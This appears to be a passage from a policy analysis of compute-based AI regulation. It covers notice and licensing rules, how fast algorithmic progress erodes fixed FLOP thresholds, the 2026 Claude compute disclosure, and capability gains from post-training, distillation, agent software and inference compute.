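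A government could also respond faster by keeping people on site. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Such a team would not have to negotiate access for each model and might hear about a run before the formal notice. Lena considers access necessary but insufficient, because developers still decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Lena proposes a public classification of those decisions, so that officials could at least see which ones a developer had made. Agreeing on what "safe" means and how much testing is enough takes time but does not require a finished model, so officials could start as soon as they receive a notice.

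### What the planned number reveals about the model

Officials who receive a notice also have to decide how much effort to spend on the planned model. The number of operations is only a rough guide. Compute predicts a model's loss better than it predicts anything else, but officials cannot calculate even the loss, because the fitted values in the scaling law depend on the developer's data and methods, and an EU notice does not have to include them.

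Specific skills are harder to predict, even for the developer. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* pooled existing results and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Meta's accurate forecast of Llama 3's performance on school science questions was therefore better than developers can usually expect.

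A rough calculation shows how widely outcomes vary. Suppose a typical model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure for Llama 3 405B, scores 50% on MMLU-Pro, the test Mertens and colleagues used. They found that the odds of a correct answer multiply by 2.2 with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a typical model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 5.3 times as much, would score about 64%.

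But models from the same company also differ in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If models are spread symmetrically around the typical one, four out of five models of this size would score between 48% and 77%. The bottom of that range is below the typical smaller model's score. Differences between companies would widen the range.

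Nobody has a comparable formula for how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Officials can judge from the planned compute alone whether a run is unusually large, but not which danger to prepare for. They would have to design tests for biological risks, hacking and loss of control, which is another reason to want early notice. A developer's forecasts would help them set priorities, but the EU expects forecasts only from providers that contest their classification.

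### Requiring permission, or capping runs

Under all of these rules, training can start on schedule even if officials object. A licensing rule would use the same trigger but forbid the run until an authority approved it, so officials could not run out of time to review it. If the developer in the example applied on January 30 and the authority took 60 days, training would start on March 31 instead of March 1. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 per chip per hour, leaving 64,000 H100s idle for those 30 days would cost about $83 million, a third of the cost of the run. The loss would be smaller if the developer used the chips for other work.

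A licensing rule would also give developers a reason to apply early, because each day they waited to apply would delay training by a day. Under a notice rule, a developer that dislikes scrutiny gains by filing on the last permitted day, or by putting off the estimate that triggers the deadline. Under a licensing rule, it would probably apply as soon as its plans were firm, so officials would learn of the run earlier than they do now.

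The main argument against licensing is that the authority would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. If a planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could produce anything from a mediocre model to an excellent one, a decision based on the run's size would block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone only if the developer can later relax them, but if the authority refuses to allow training, nobody finds out whether the model would have been harmless.

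This objection is much weaker if the licence depends only on things officials can inspect in advance. They can check in January whether a data centre is secure and whether the developer can shut down a run and has a credible plan for testing. SB 1047 would have required similar precautions without requiring approval. A separate decision about internal use could then wait for test results. This narrower licence would deal with the risk of theft, for which 30 days' notice is least adequate, without asking officials to predict a model's abilities.

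Licensing would also require a capable authority. The AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when Stan reported on it in July 2026, could not examine tens of planned runs thoroughly within weeks. It would have to delay them or approve them with little scrutiny. Long delays would favour established companies, which can use their chips for other products while they wait. A higher threshold for licences than for notices would reduce both problems.

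In the United States, the June 2026 order does not authorise licensing, so a licensing requirement would need another legal basis, most obviously an act of Congress. Levi and colleagues report that some commentators fear even the voluntary arrangement could lead to stricter regulation, while others consider it too weak to address the threat.

A national licence applies only within one country's reach, so a developer might move its training elsewhere. Proposals for international treaties address this by setting a common limit. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposed limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The example run would be legal under the highest, at a fifth of the limit, but 200 times too large under the lowest. The lowest limit would also prohibit a new run a thirtieth of the size of the one that produced Llama 3 405B, a model anyone can already download.

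The case for a cap is strongest if dangerous abilities are hard to predict and governments are slow to respond. Under a cap, officials do not have to judge a particular model or prepare for its arrival, because nobody is allowed to train a model above the limit. A cap also removes some of the competitive pressure on developers, since none of them can gain an advantage by exceeding it. However, it blocks useful models along with dangerous ones, because it does not test whether a model is dangerous.

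Cheating is a much bigger problem for a cap than for a notice rule. A developer that hides a run from a notice rule avoids some questions, but its rivals can still train models just as large. If it secretly breaks a cap, it could end up with a model that nobody else is allowed to build. Governments would therefore need a way to find hidden runs before they could rely on a cap, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of doing so. A treaty would need data-centre inspections or chip monitoring from the start, whereas a notice rule can begin with developers' own reports and add checks later.

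## How fast do better algorithms undermine a fixed threshold?

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, a capability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP falls below a 10^26 threshold after about a year and a half. A developer can then reach it without giving the notice that a rule with that threshold requires. The yearly factor, three in this example, is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.6 to 60, so the fall could take anywhere from five months to more than three years. In December 2026, a co-founder of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

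### How a capability slips under the threshold

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a capability that took C FLOP at first takes

C(t) = C ÷ g^t

after t years. Effective compute expresses the same improvement the other way round. It is the training compute multiplied by the improvement in methods since a base year, or C × g^t. With g = 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now would be worth 9 × 10^26 FLOP in today's methods.

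The capability reaches a threshold T when C ÷ g^t equals T, which happens after

t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a capability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a threshold of 10^26, g = 3 gives ln 5 ÷ ln 3, or about 1.5 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, each close to a published estimate, and for the EU's threshold.

| Yearly factor g | Compute needed after one year | Falls below 10^26 after | Falls below 10^25 after |
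|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.4 years | 8.3 years |
| 2.1 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10^25 | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 16 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7 months | 1.4 years |
| 60 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 5 months | 11 months |

Lowering a threshold tenfold makes it last ln 10 ÷ ln g years longer, which is about two years if g is 3 and ten months if g is 16.

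Better algorithms leave the notice period intact until the compute needed for a capability falls below the threshold, and then eliminate it. Suppose a rule with a 10^26 FLOP threshold gives officials 30 days' notice before training. A developer that needs 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the capability gives the full 30 days, but gives no notice once better methods reduce the requirement to 0.9 × 10^26. The time between the notice and the finished model does shrink somewhat before then, because a smaller run finishes sooner on the same machines. Once the notice is gone, learning to respond faster doesn't give officials any lead time, and they may not even know that the capability has fallen below the threshold, because the best evidence would be a training run that nobody had to report.

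### Measuring the rate

Researchers estimate g in two main ways. They can pick a level of capability and track over time the least compute any model has used to reach it, or they can fit an equation that links compute, capability and time across many models. Both methods need compute figures, which developers mostly keep secret, and tests that stay useful for years, although leading models soon get close to full marks on most tests.

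The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of roughly 3 each year. A later calculation with more data gave a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64 for that yearly factor.

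Ho has since criticised the paper's assumptions in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter. The equation was based on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods on any given date, which Ho calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that true progress might have been as much as nine times slower.

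Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round the shortage of long-lasting tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then had to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, which is difficult because newer models usually have more of both. Their solution was to look at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within such a family, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the slope of that line, k, measures what compute contributes by itself. The yearly factor is then

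g = exp(Δb ÷ k),

where Δb is the yearly rise in capability that compute does not explain. With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, g comes out at about 6.

The estimate is very uncertain because k is inside an exponential and the paper had only three usable model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The first two generations gave yearly factors of 5 and 4, but the third gave 20. Its slope was flatter, so in the equation compute accounts for less of the overall improvement and methods for more. Across all three families, the range was 1 (no progress) to 50.

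The rate of algorithmic progress can also be checked against prices. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. When they included only open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, the factor was about 3 a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate and to a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). But these are prices for running models, and a threshold counts the compute used to train them, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

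Ho's best guess is now that efficiency improves by a factor of about 10 a year across all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though Ho says the answer might change from day to day. The higher figure partly reflects post-training, which most earlier estimates measured poorly. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by stronger models.

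One comparison in the same article implies a lower rate, a factor of 2 to 5 a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The highest estimates are also hard to reconcile with the ceilings Zhang and colleagues measured, which were mostly stable outside mathematics. A single value of g may therefore be misleading, since models trained below a threshold could gain some capabilities years before others.

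### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing individual improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying these factors together gave a predicted combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold because some improvements overlap.

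Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test. The 2024 paper had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM in the experiments was 6.3-fold for a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold for one of 3 × 10^16.

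Extrapolating these results to the large runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that efficiency doubled about every 13 months, or grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Most of that growth came from the switch to the Transformer. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of about 1.6 a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

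If this account is right, the formula's smooth curve poorly describes how a threshold loses effectiveness. A threshold might work well for several years, then stop covering a whole group of capabilities soon after someone invents a method as important as the Transformer. Officials could not rely on small experiments to predict this, because such a method may look unimpressive until someone tries it in a large training run.

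Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Transformers that use only part of their parameters on each token. A series of ever larger models of this type seems to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but only a constant factor of 2 when compared with ordinary Transformers. A regulator setting a threshold today needs the rate relative to today's methods, but most published estimates use older baselines.

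The experiments' small scale is a serious weakness, however. The largest used about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold, and Epoch AI objects that the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also exclude methods developed after 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, which has since become a major source of improvement. They give good reason to doubt that progress follows a neat exponential, but they are only weak evidence that it will be slow at 10^26 FLOP, where methods that work better at scale should help most.

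### Followers and leaders

Estimates also differ because some measure the gains that better methods bring to the most capable models, while others measure catch-up, which is how soon other developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up is usually the relevant rate for a fixed threshold, and it is probably the faster of the two.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given score fell from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a trend line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median trend line, and by a factor of nearly 60 a year on a weighted average of the lines.

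These estimates are uncertain. The lines for individual scores imply factors from 2 to about 30,000 a year, and none rests on more than eight models. One critic objected that two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had driven the result, because almost any successor would look efficient by comparison. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the average dropped to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic conceded the point. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because models that reason at length shift part of the computation from training to use. Scher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

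Even so, the two largely agreed on the direction. The critic considered a factor of 3 a year too low for catch-up and forecast that a score that took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach in September 2025 would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, nearly 13 times less.

Followers have an advantage because they know that the capability is achievable and can train on the leader's output. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its parent model's abilities for 3% of the compute. Some studies exclude distilled models to measure algorithmic progress more cleanly, but this makes their results less relevant to the EU's rule, which doesn't count the parent's compute.

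*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets a more capable model from its existing budget. In the paper's illustration, the largest spender is the first to reach a dangerous capability, and a developer with a moderate budget reaches it later. As methods keep improving, both reach much higher performance.

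The access effect takes followers out of a rule's reach. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $350 million. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the same capability needs just under a fifth of the compute after 1.5 years. If the compute a dollar buys also keeps doubling every two years, the cost falls to about $42 million. Many more companies could pay that, without having to give notice under a 10^26 rule.

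But the leader's run was above the threshold, so officials heard about it before anyone had the capability, and they then had the whole catch-up period to prepare for the followers. That period is a year and a half if g is 3 and seven months if g is 16, both longer than the 136 days between notice and internal use in the last section's EU example. The leader's notice can therefore serve as a warning about later, smaller models, but only if somebody examines the leader's model and recognises the danger.

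The performance effect is more mixed. If leading developers put their savings into ever larger runs, the newest dangers will keep appearing above the threshold. That was a reasonable expectation in 2024, when Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. But leading developers could also keep their runs the same size and rely on better methods. With g = 3, a developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for every model would gain as much in two years as if it had increased its compute ninefold, without crossing 10^26. A new danger could then first appear in a model that no one had to report, and officials would have no earlier notice from a leading developer to help them prepare.

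### Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic seems to have come close to doing this in 2026. On December 4, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses, and that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. McCandlish wrote in his post, which a forum commenter quotes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that these models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

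McCandlish explained that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, not just more compute. Progress might even speed up without much larger runs, because AI systems were doing more of the research into algorithms. In that case, g in the formula would rise and every date in the table would come sooner. But Ho suspects that a shortage of compute would hold back such an acceleration, because some improvements only help in larger runs.

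According to IT之家, McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss some highly capable models and that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, so at least some of them must fall between the two thresholds, where the EU's rule would cover them.

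The disclosure is valuable because developers normally keep such figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a competitive downside. The figures also make Anthropic look good, since it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But a company trying to escape regulation would be very unlikely to volunteer them while recommending a change that would regulate more of its own models.

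McCandlish's statement left out most of what a regulator would need, including the names of the models below 10^26 and a figure for any of them. backslashN reports a later clarification that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning, which rules out the simplest reason they might be misleading. It is still unclear whether they include the compute used to train any larger model from which a smaller one learned. If a Claude model below the threshold owed its abilities to a larger model above it, regulators would have received notice of the larger model under a planned-compute trigger, and the disclosure would be another case of the access effect. If the Claude model reached the frontier without such help, regulators would have received no notice.

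The most capable models may well have been exceptions, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and Opus 5.5 were above that level and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates from Anthropic's total computing power that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. If these guesses are right, a 10^26 rule would still have given notice of the models that worried governments most in 2026.

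Such notice might not remain useful for long. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that improvements made in 2026, after its pre-training, cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. A developer with those improvements could now match it with 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are guesses, but they illustrate how soon developers might be able to reach a capability at the threshold after it first appears well above it.

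Other capable models provide similar evidence. In 2025, the writer Ethan Mollick described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic replied that it was not, and that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a correction that Willison reproduces. The company added that future models would be much bigger, yet most of those it released in 2026 evidently stayed below 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably reverse the decline.

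Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold and a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B. On the index that Scher used, it scored about 66, while Llama had scored between 25 and 30 14 months earlier. Some of that difference probably reflects reasoning and tuning to benchmarks. But under the AI Act, only Llama, the older and weaker model, would be presumed to have systemic risk.

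### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in general in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of thresholds, which are a first filter and only have to pick out models for a closer look. They also argued that better algorithms are not a way of dodging the rules, because they arrive gradually and regulators can adjust the threshold in response.

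The reply works well against the complaint that compute is imprecise, as long as the filter's mistakes are harmless. When the filter catches a safe model, the developer fills in some forms and the closer look corrects the error. But better algorithms make it more common for the filter to miss a dangerous model, which is a more serious mistake because a missed model never gets the closer look.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated less gradually than Heim and Koessler suggest. The average relationship between compute and capability may shift slowly, but each capability has a date after which developers can reach it with less compute than the threshold, so regulators get no notice. Whether regulators can lower the threshold in time depends on the law, and California's law leaves changes to the legislature. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year (g =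 3), a one-year delay in lowering the threshold means the rules miss any capability that needed up to three times the threshold at the start of that year.

Heim and Koessler also note an opposite effect. As computation gets cheaper, more developers with modest resources cross a fixed threshold, and many of their models may be harmless. Given how widely Mertens and colleagues found efficiency to vary, no single threshold could suit every developer, since the same number can be too low for a wasteful one and too high for an efficient one.

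Hooker was therefore right that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but the 2026 disclosures do not establish that compute has stopped mattering. McCandlish still calls compute an important basis for AI development. A threshold that applies before training can give notice of the largest training runs for as long as leading developers need such runs for their most capable models. Anthropic's figures are evidence that at least one leading developer has advanced the frontier without them, and federal law does not require its American competitors to disclose whether they have done the same.

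## How much capability arrives after the planned run?

Training a model to reason at length can raise its scores on mathematics and science tests about as much as using ten times more pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives tenfold as its central estimate for the first such models, from 2024 and 2025, with a range from 1 to 100. The extra training probably added less than 20% to their training compute. A developer can therefore estimate its training compute correctly and stay under a threshold, but still produce a model that performs as well as others trained with compute well above it.

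Reinforcement learning once took a tiny share of training compute, but for a few recent models it has taken more than pre-training. Most rules count this compute toward the threshold. They generally don't cover the software that turns a model into an agent or the compute used for longer reasoning once people use the model.

### Four sources of later gains

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of good answers both change the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one such task, used to train a coding model that the software company Cursor released in May 2026. An AI agent removes one feature from a working program, and Composer has to write it again. The program's own tests determine whether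 it succeeded.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides reinforcement learning compute into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. By the arithmetic behind the 6 × P × D formula, generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and updating the model on it takes about six. A developer that applied the formula only to the tokens used for updates would miss about a quarter of the compute for those two steps, and more if it discarded some attempts.

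Distillation can pass on a stronger model's reasoning as well as its answers, even if the stronger model has an older base. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V2.5 model to reason and used the result to help teach the newer V3, which then became the base for the reasoning model R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that all of V3's post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train the model, or less than 0.2%.

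Tools and agent software can improve a model without further training. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Agent software is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, lets it search the web or run code, returns the results to it and saves notes for later steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that connected GPT-4 to web search and laboratory equipment. Given a one-line request to make a drug such as ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure and write the instructions for a robot.

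The simplest way to use more inference compute on a task is to let the model reason for longer. Another is to generate many answers and choose one, by majority vote or with a second model trained to recognise correct solutions. Agent software also increases inference compute, because every step requires another call to the model.

### Measuring the gains in training compute

To compare such different improvements, Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement. They take a model trained with C FLOP, improve it and measure its score. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the improvement:

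compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds an improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The model would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the improvement took little or no training, the official total is still about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model remains under a 10^26 threshold.

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results from the early 2020s. Most techniques had gains above 5, and many above 20. The one-time training they required typically took less than 1% of the original compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The table gives some of their estimates.

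| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on some tests, none in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software that explores several solutions and learns from errors | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
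| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Distilling a larger model's explanations into a small one | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

These figures are rough and probably overstate the gains. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and people who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best. The estimate for step-by-step prompting relied on a large model that was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Newer models gave much smaller gains.

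A large gain can also simply mean that more pre-training would barely help with the task. One calculation for the scientific papers combined with majority voting produced a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. A developer also can't simply multiply the gains, because techniques aimed at the same task probably overlap. Five improvements worth a factor of 5 each would otherwise come to 3,125. In the example above, the model matches one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP only on tasks the improvement helps with, whereas five times more pre-training would have improved it more broadly.

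The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 were different in this respect. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, only about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. The benefit in ordinary work is probably less consistent, because benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the easiest to train for.

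### The growth of reinforcement learning

The first reasoning models used so little reinforcement learning that it would hardly have affected whether they crossed a compute threshold. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* suggests that it raised total training compute by roughly 1%. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, o1, which on that assumption would be only about 10% of pre-training compute. In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

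Cursor appears to have gone further by starting from someone else's model. According to the agency Digital Applied, post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own training. If Moonshot's work accounts for the other 15%, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as the original model took. The European Commission said in 2025 that few modifications reached even a third of the original compute, an expectation it may need to revise.

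*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the resulting product, Composer 2.5, came third on an independent index of coding agents. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a similar case. Cognition, another maker of coding software, applied more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, which had already had a great deal of it. The score on one coding benchmark rose from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The score on a harder test of command-line work rose by a similar amount but reached only 27.3%, about half of Fable's 55.8%. A company without its own frontier-scale pre-training run can apparently reach the frontier in part of a field, but not all of it.

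Further gains from reinforcement learning are requiring more and more compute. Ord found that 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition test from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more compute. Developers could manage such increases when reinforcement learning used almost no compute. But once it uses as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, from two units (one for each) to eleven (one for pre-training and ten for reinforcement learning).

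Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's slopes come from a handful of points on OpenAI's charts. It also argues that methods have probably improved since o1, citing an experiment in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope, though at much smaller scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) supports part of each position, finding that returns follow a predictable S-shaped curve that levels off, but that the choice of method affects how well a model scales.

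A rule that counts post-training compute will capture more of the improvement from post-training than it used to. If a model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, an equal amount of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26, and ten times as much would bring it to 6.6 × 10^26. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares the resources that complete frontier post-training now requires with those that pre-training required in early 2023. Large reinforcement learning runs need plans and chips, as large pre-training runs do, so regulators could get notice of them too.

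### Longer reasoning when people use the model

Training a model to reason helps partly because it lets the model use more inference compute. Epoch AI splits the tenfold gain about equally between the training and longer reasoning, a factor of roughly 3 each. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord gives longer reasoning most of the credit.

Epoch AI and Ord seem to disagree because they handled the length of answers differently. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning switched off, to its predecessor. The newer model still wrote two to three times as many tokens, so some of the improvement credited to training probably came from inference. Ord compared the two models at the same length and found a smaller benefit from training, but also found that the newer model could make productive use of about 30 times more reasoning.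 Ord's comparison better separates the effects of training and inference, and it implies that more of the gain comes from sources that thresholds don't count.

Extra inference compute can substitute for a lot of training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about five times (10^0.7) more pre-training. This fits well with an older result from AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Davidson and colleagues found that a small version of AlphaCode with a million attempts per problem beat a larger version with a thousand attempts and about 100 times more training compute. Under Ord's rule, that thousandfold increase in attempts would be worth about 126 times more training compute. But contest problems come with example tests that eliminate many wrong answers, an advantage that few real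 tasks offer.

Many models stop improving after a certain amount of reasoning, and the wrong training can make this happen sooner. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems while limiting each attempt to about 8,000 tokens. With one set of problems, the trained model scored 41.3 percentage points higher than the original when both kept to that limit, but 22.3 points lower when both could use about 64,000 tokens. The trained model had learned to finish early, while the original kept improving with more tokens.

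*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some recent models, by contrast, keep improving when given more compute per task than they ever used on a task in training. Tillman believes that developers are still learning to produce this effect, and that better management of long tasks and teams of agents will probably strengthen it. If so, the most a model can do will increasingly depend on its user's budget.

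Budgets are growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A given level of performance is also getting cheaper. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, an OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, but a newer one needed only about 5 million that December. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. For capability in general, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found for frontier models.

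### What a correct estimate leaves out

Thresholds cover the four sources unevenly.

| Source of gain | Does its compute usually count? | Can the developer estimate it before pre-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, though separate tests may apply if another company does it | Only what it has already planned |
| Distillation | Training the student does, but under the EU's rule training the teacher does not | Partly, since a better teacher may appear later |
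| Tools and agent software | No, apart from any training in how to use them | Rarely, since outsiders can write the software |
| More inference compute per task | No, unless the developer trains a model on the output | No, since it depends on later use |

The exception for training on a model's output could become important. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined a network that judged moves quickly with a search that looked many moves ahead. The search chose better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict them, which in turn improved the search. Ord suggests that language models could improve in a similar way, with each new model learning to answer quickly what its predecessor could answer only after long reasoning. The EU's total includes compute used to generate private training data, so it would include much of this reasoning, but not the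 same reasoning done for a customer.

Suppose a developer expects to use 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and all planned post-training. It reports that figure to the EU and uses exactly that amount. Six months later, it finds a better way to teach the model to reason and uses another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on it, which brings the total to 7.2 × 10^25. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the new training makes the model perform like one trained with about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Longer reasoning on each task then brings it to the level of a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and agent software may improve it further.

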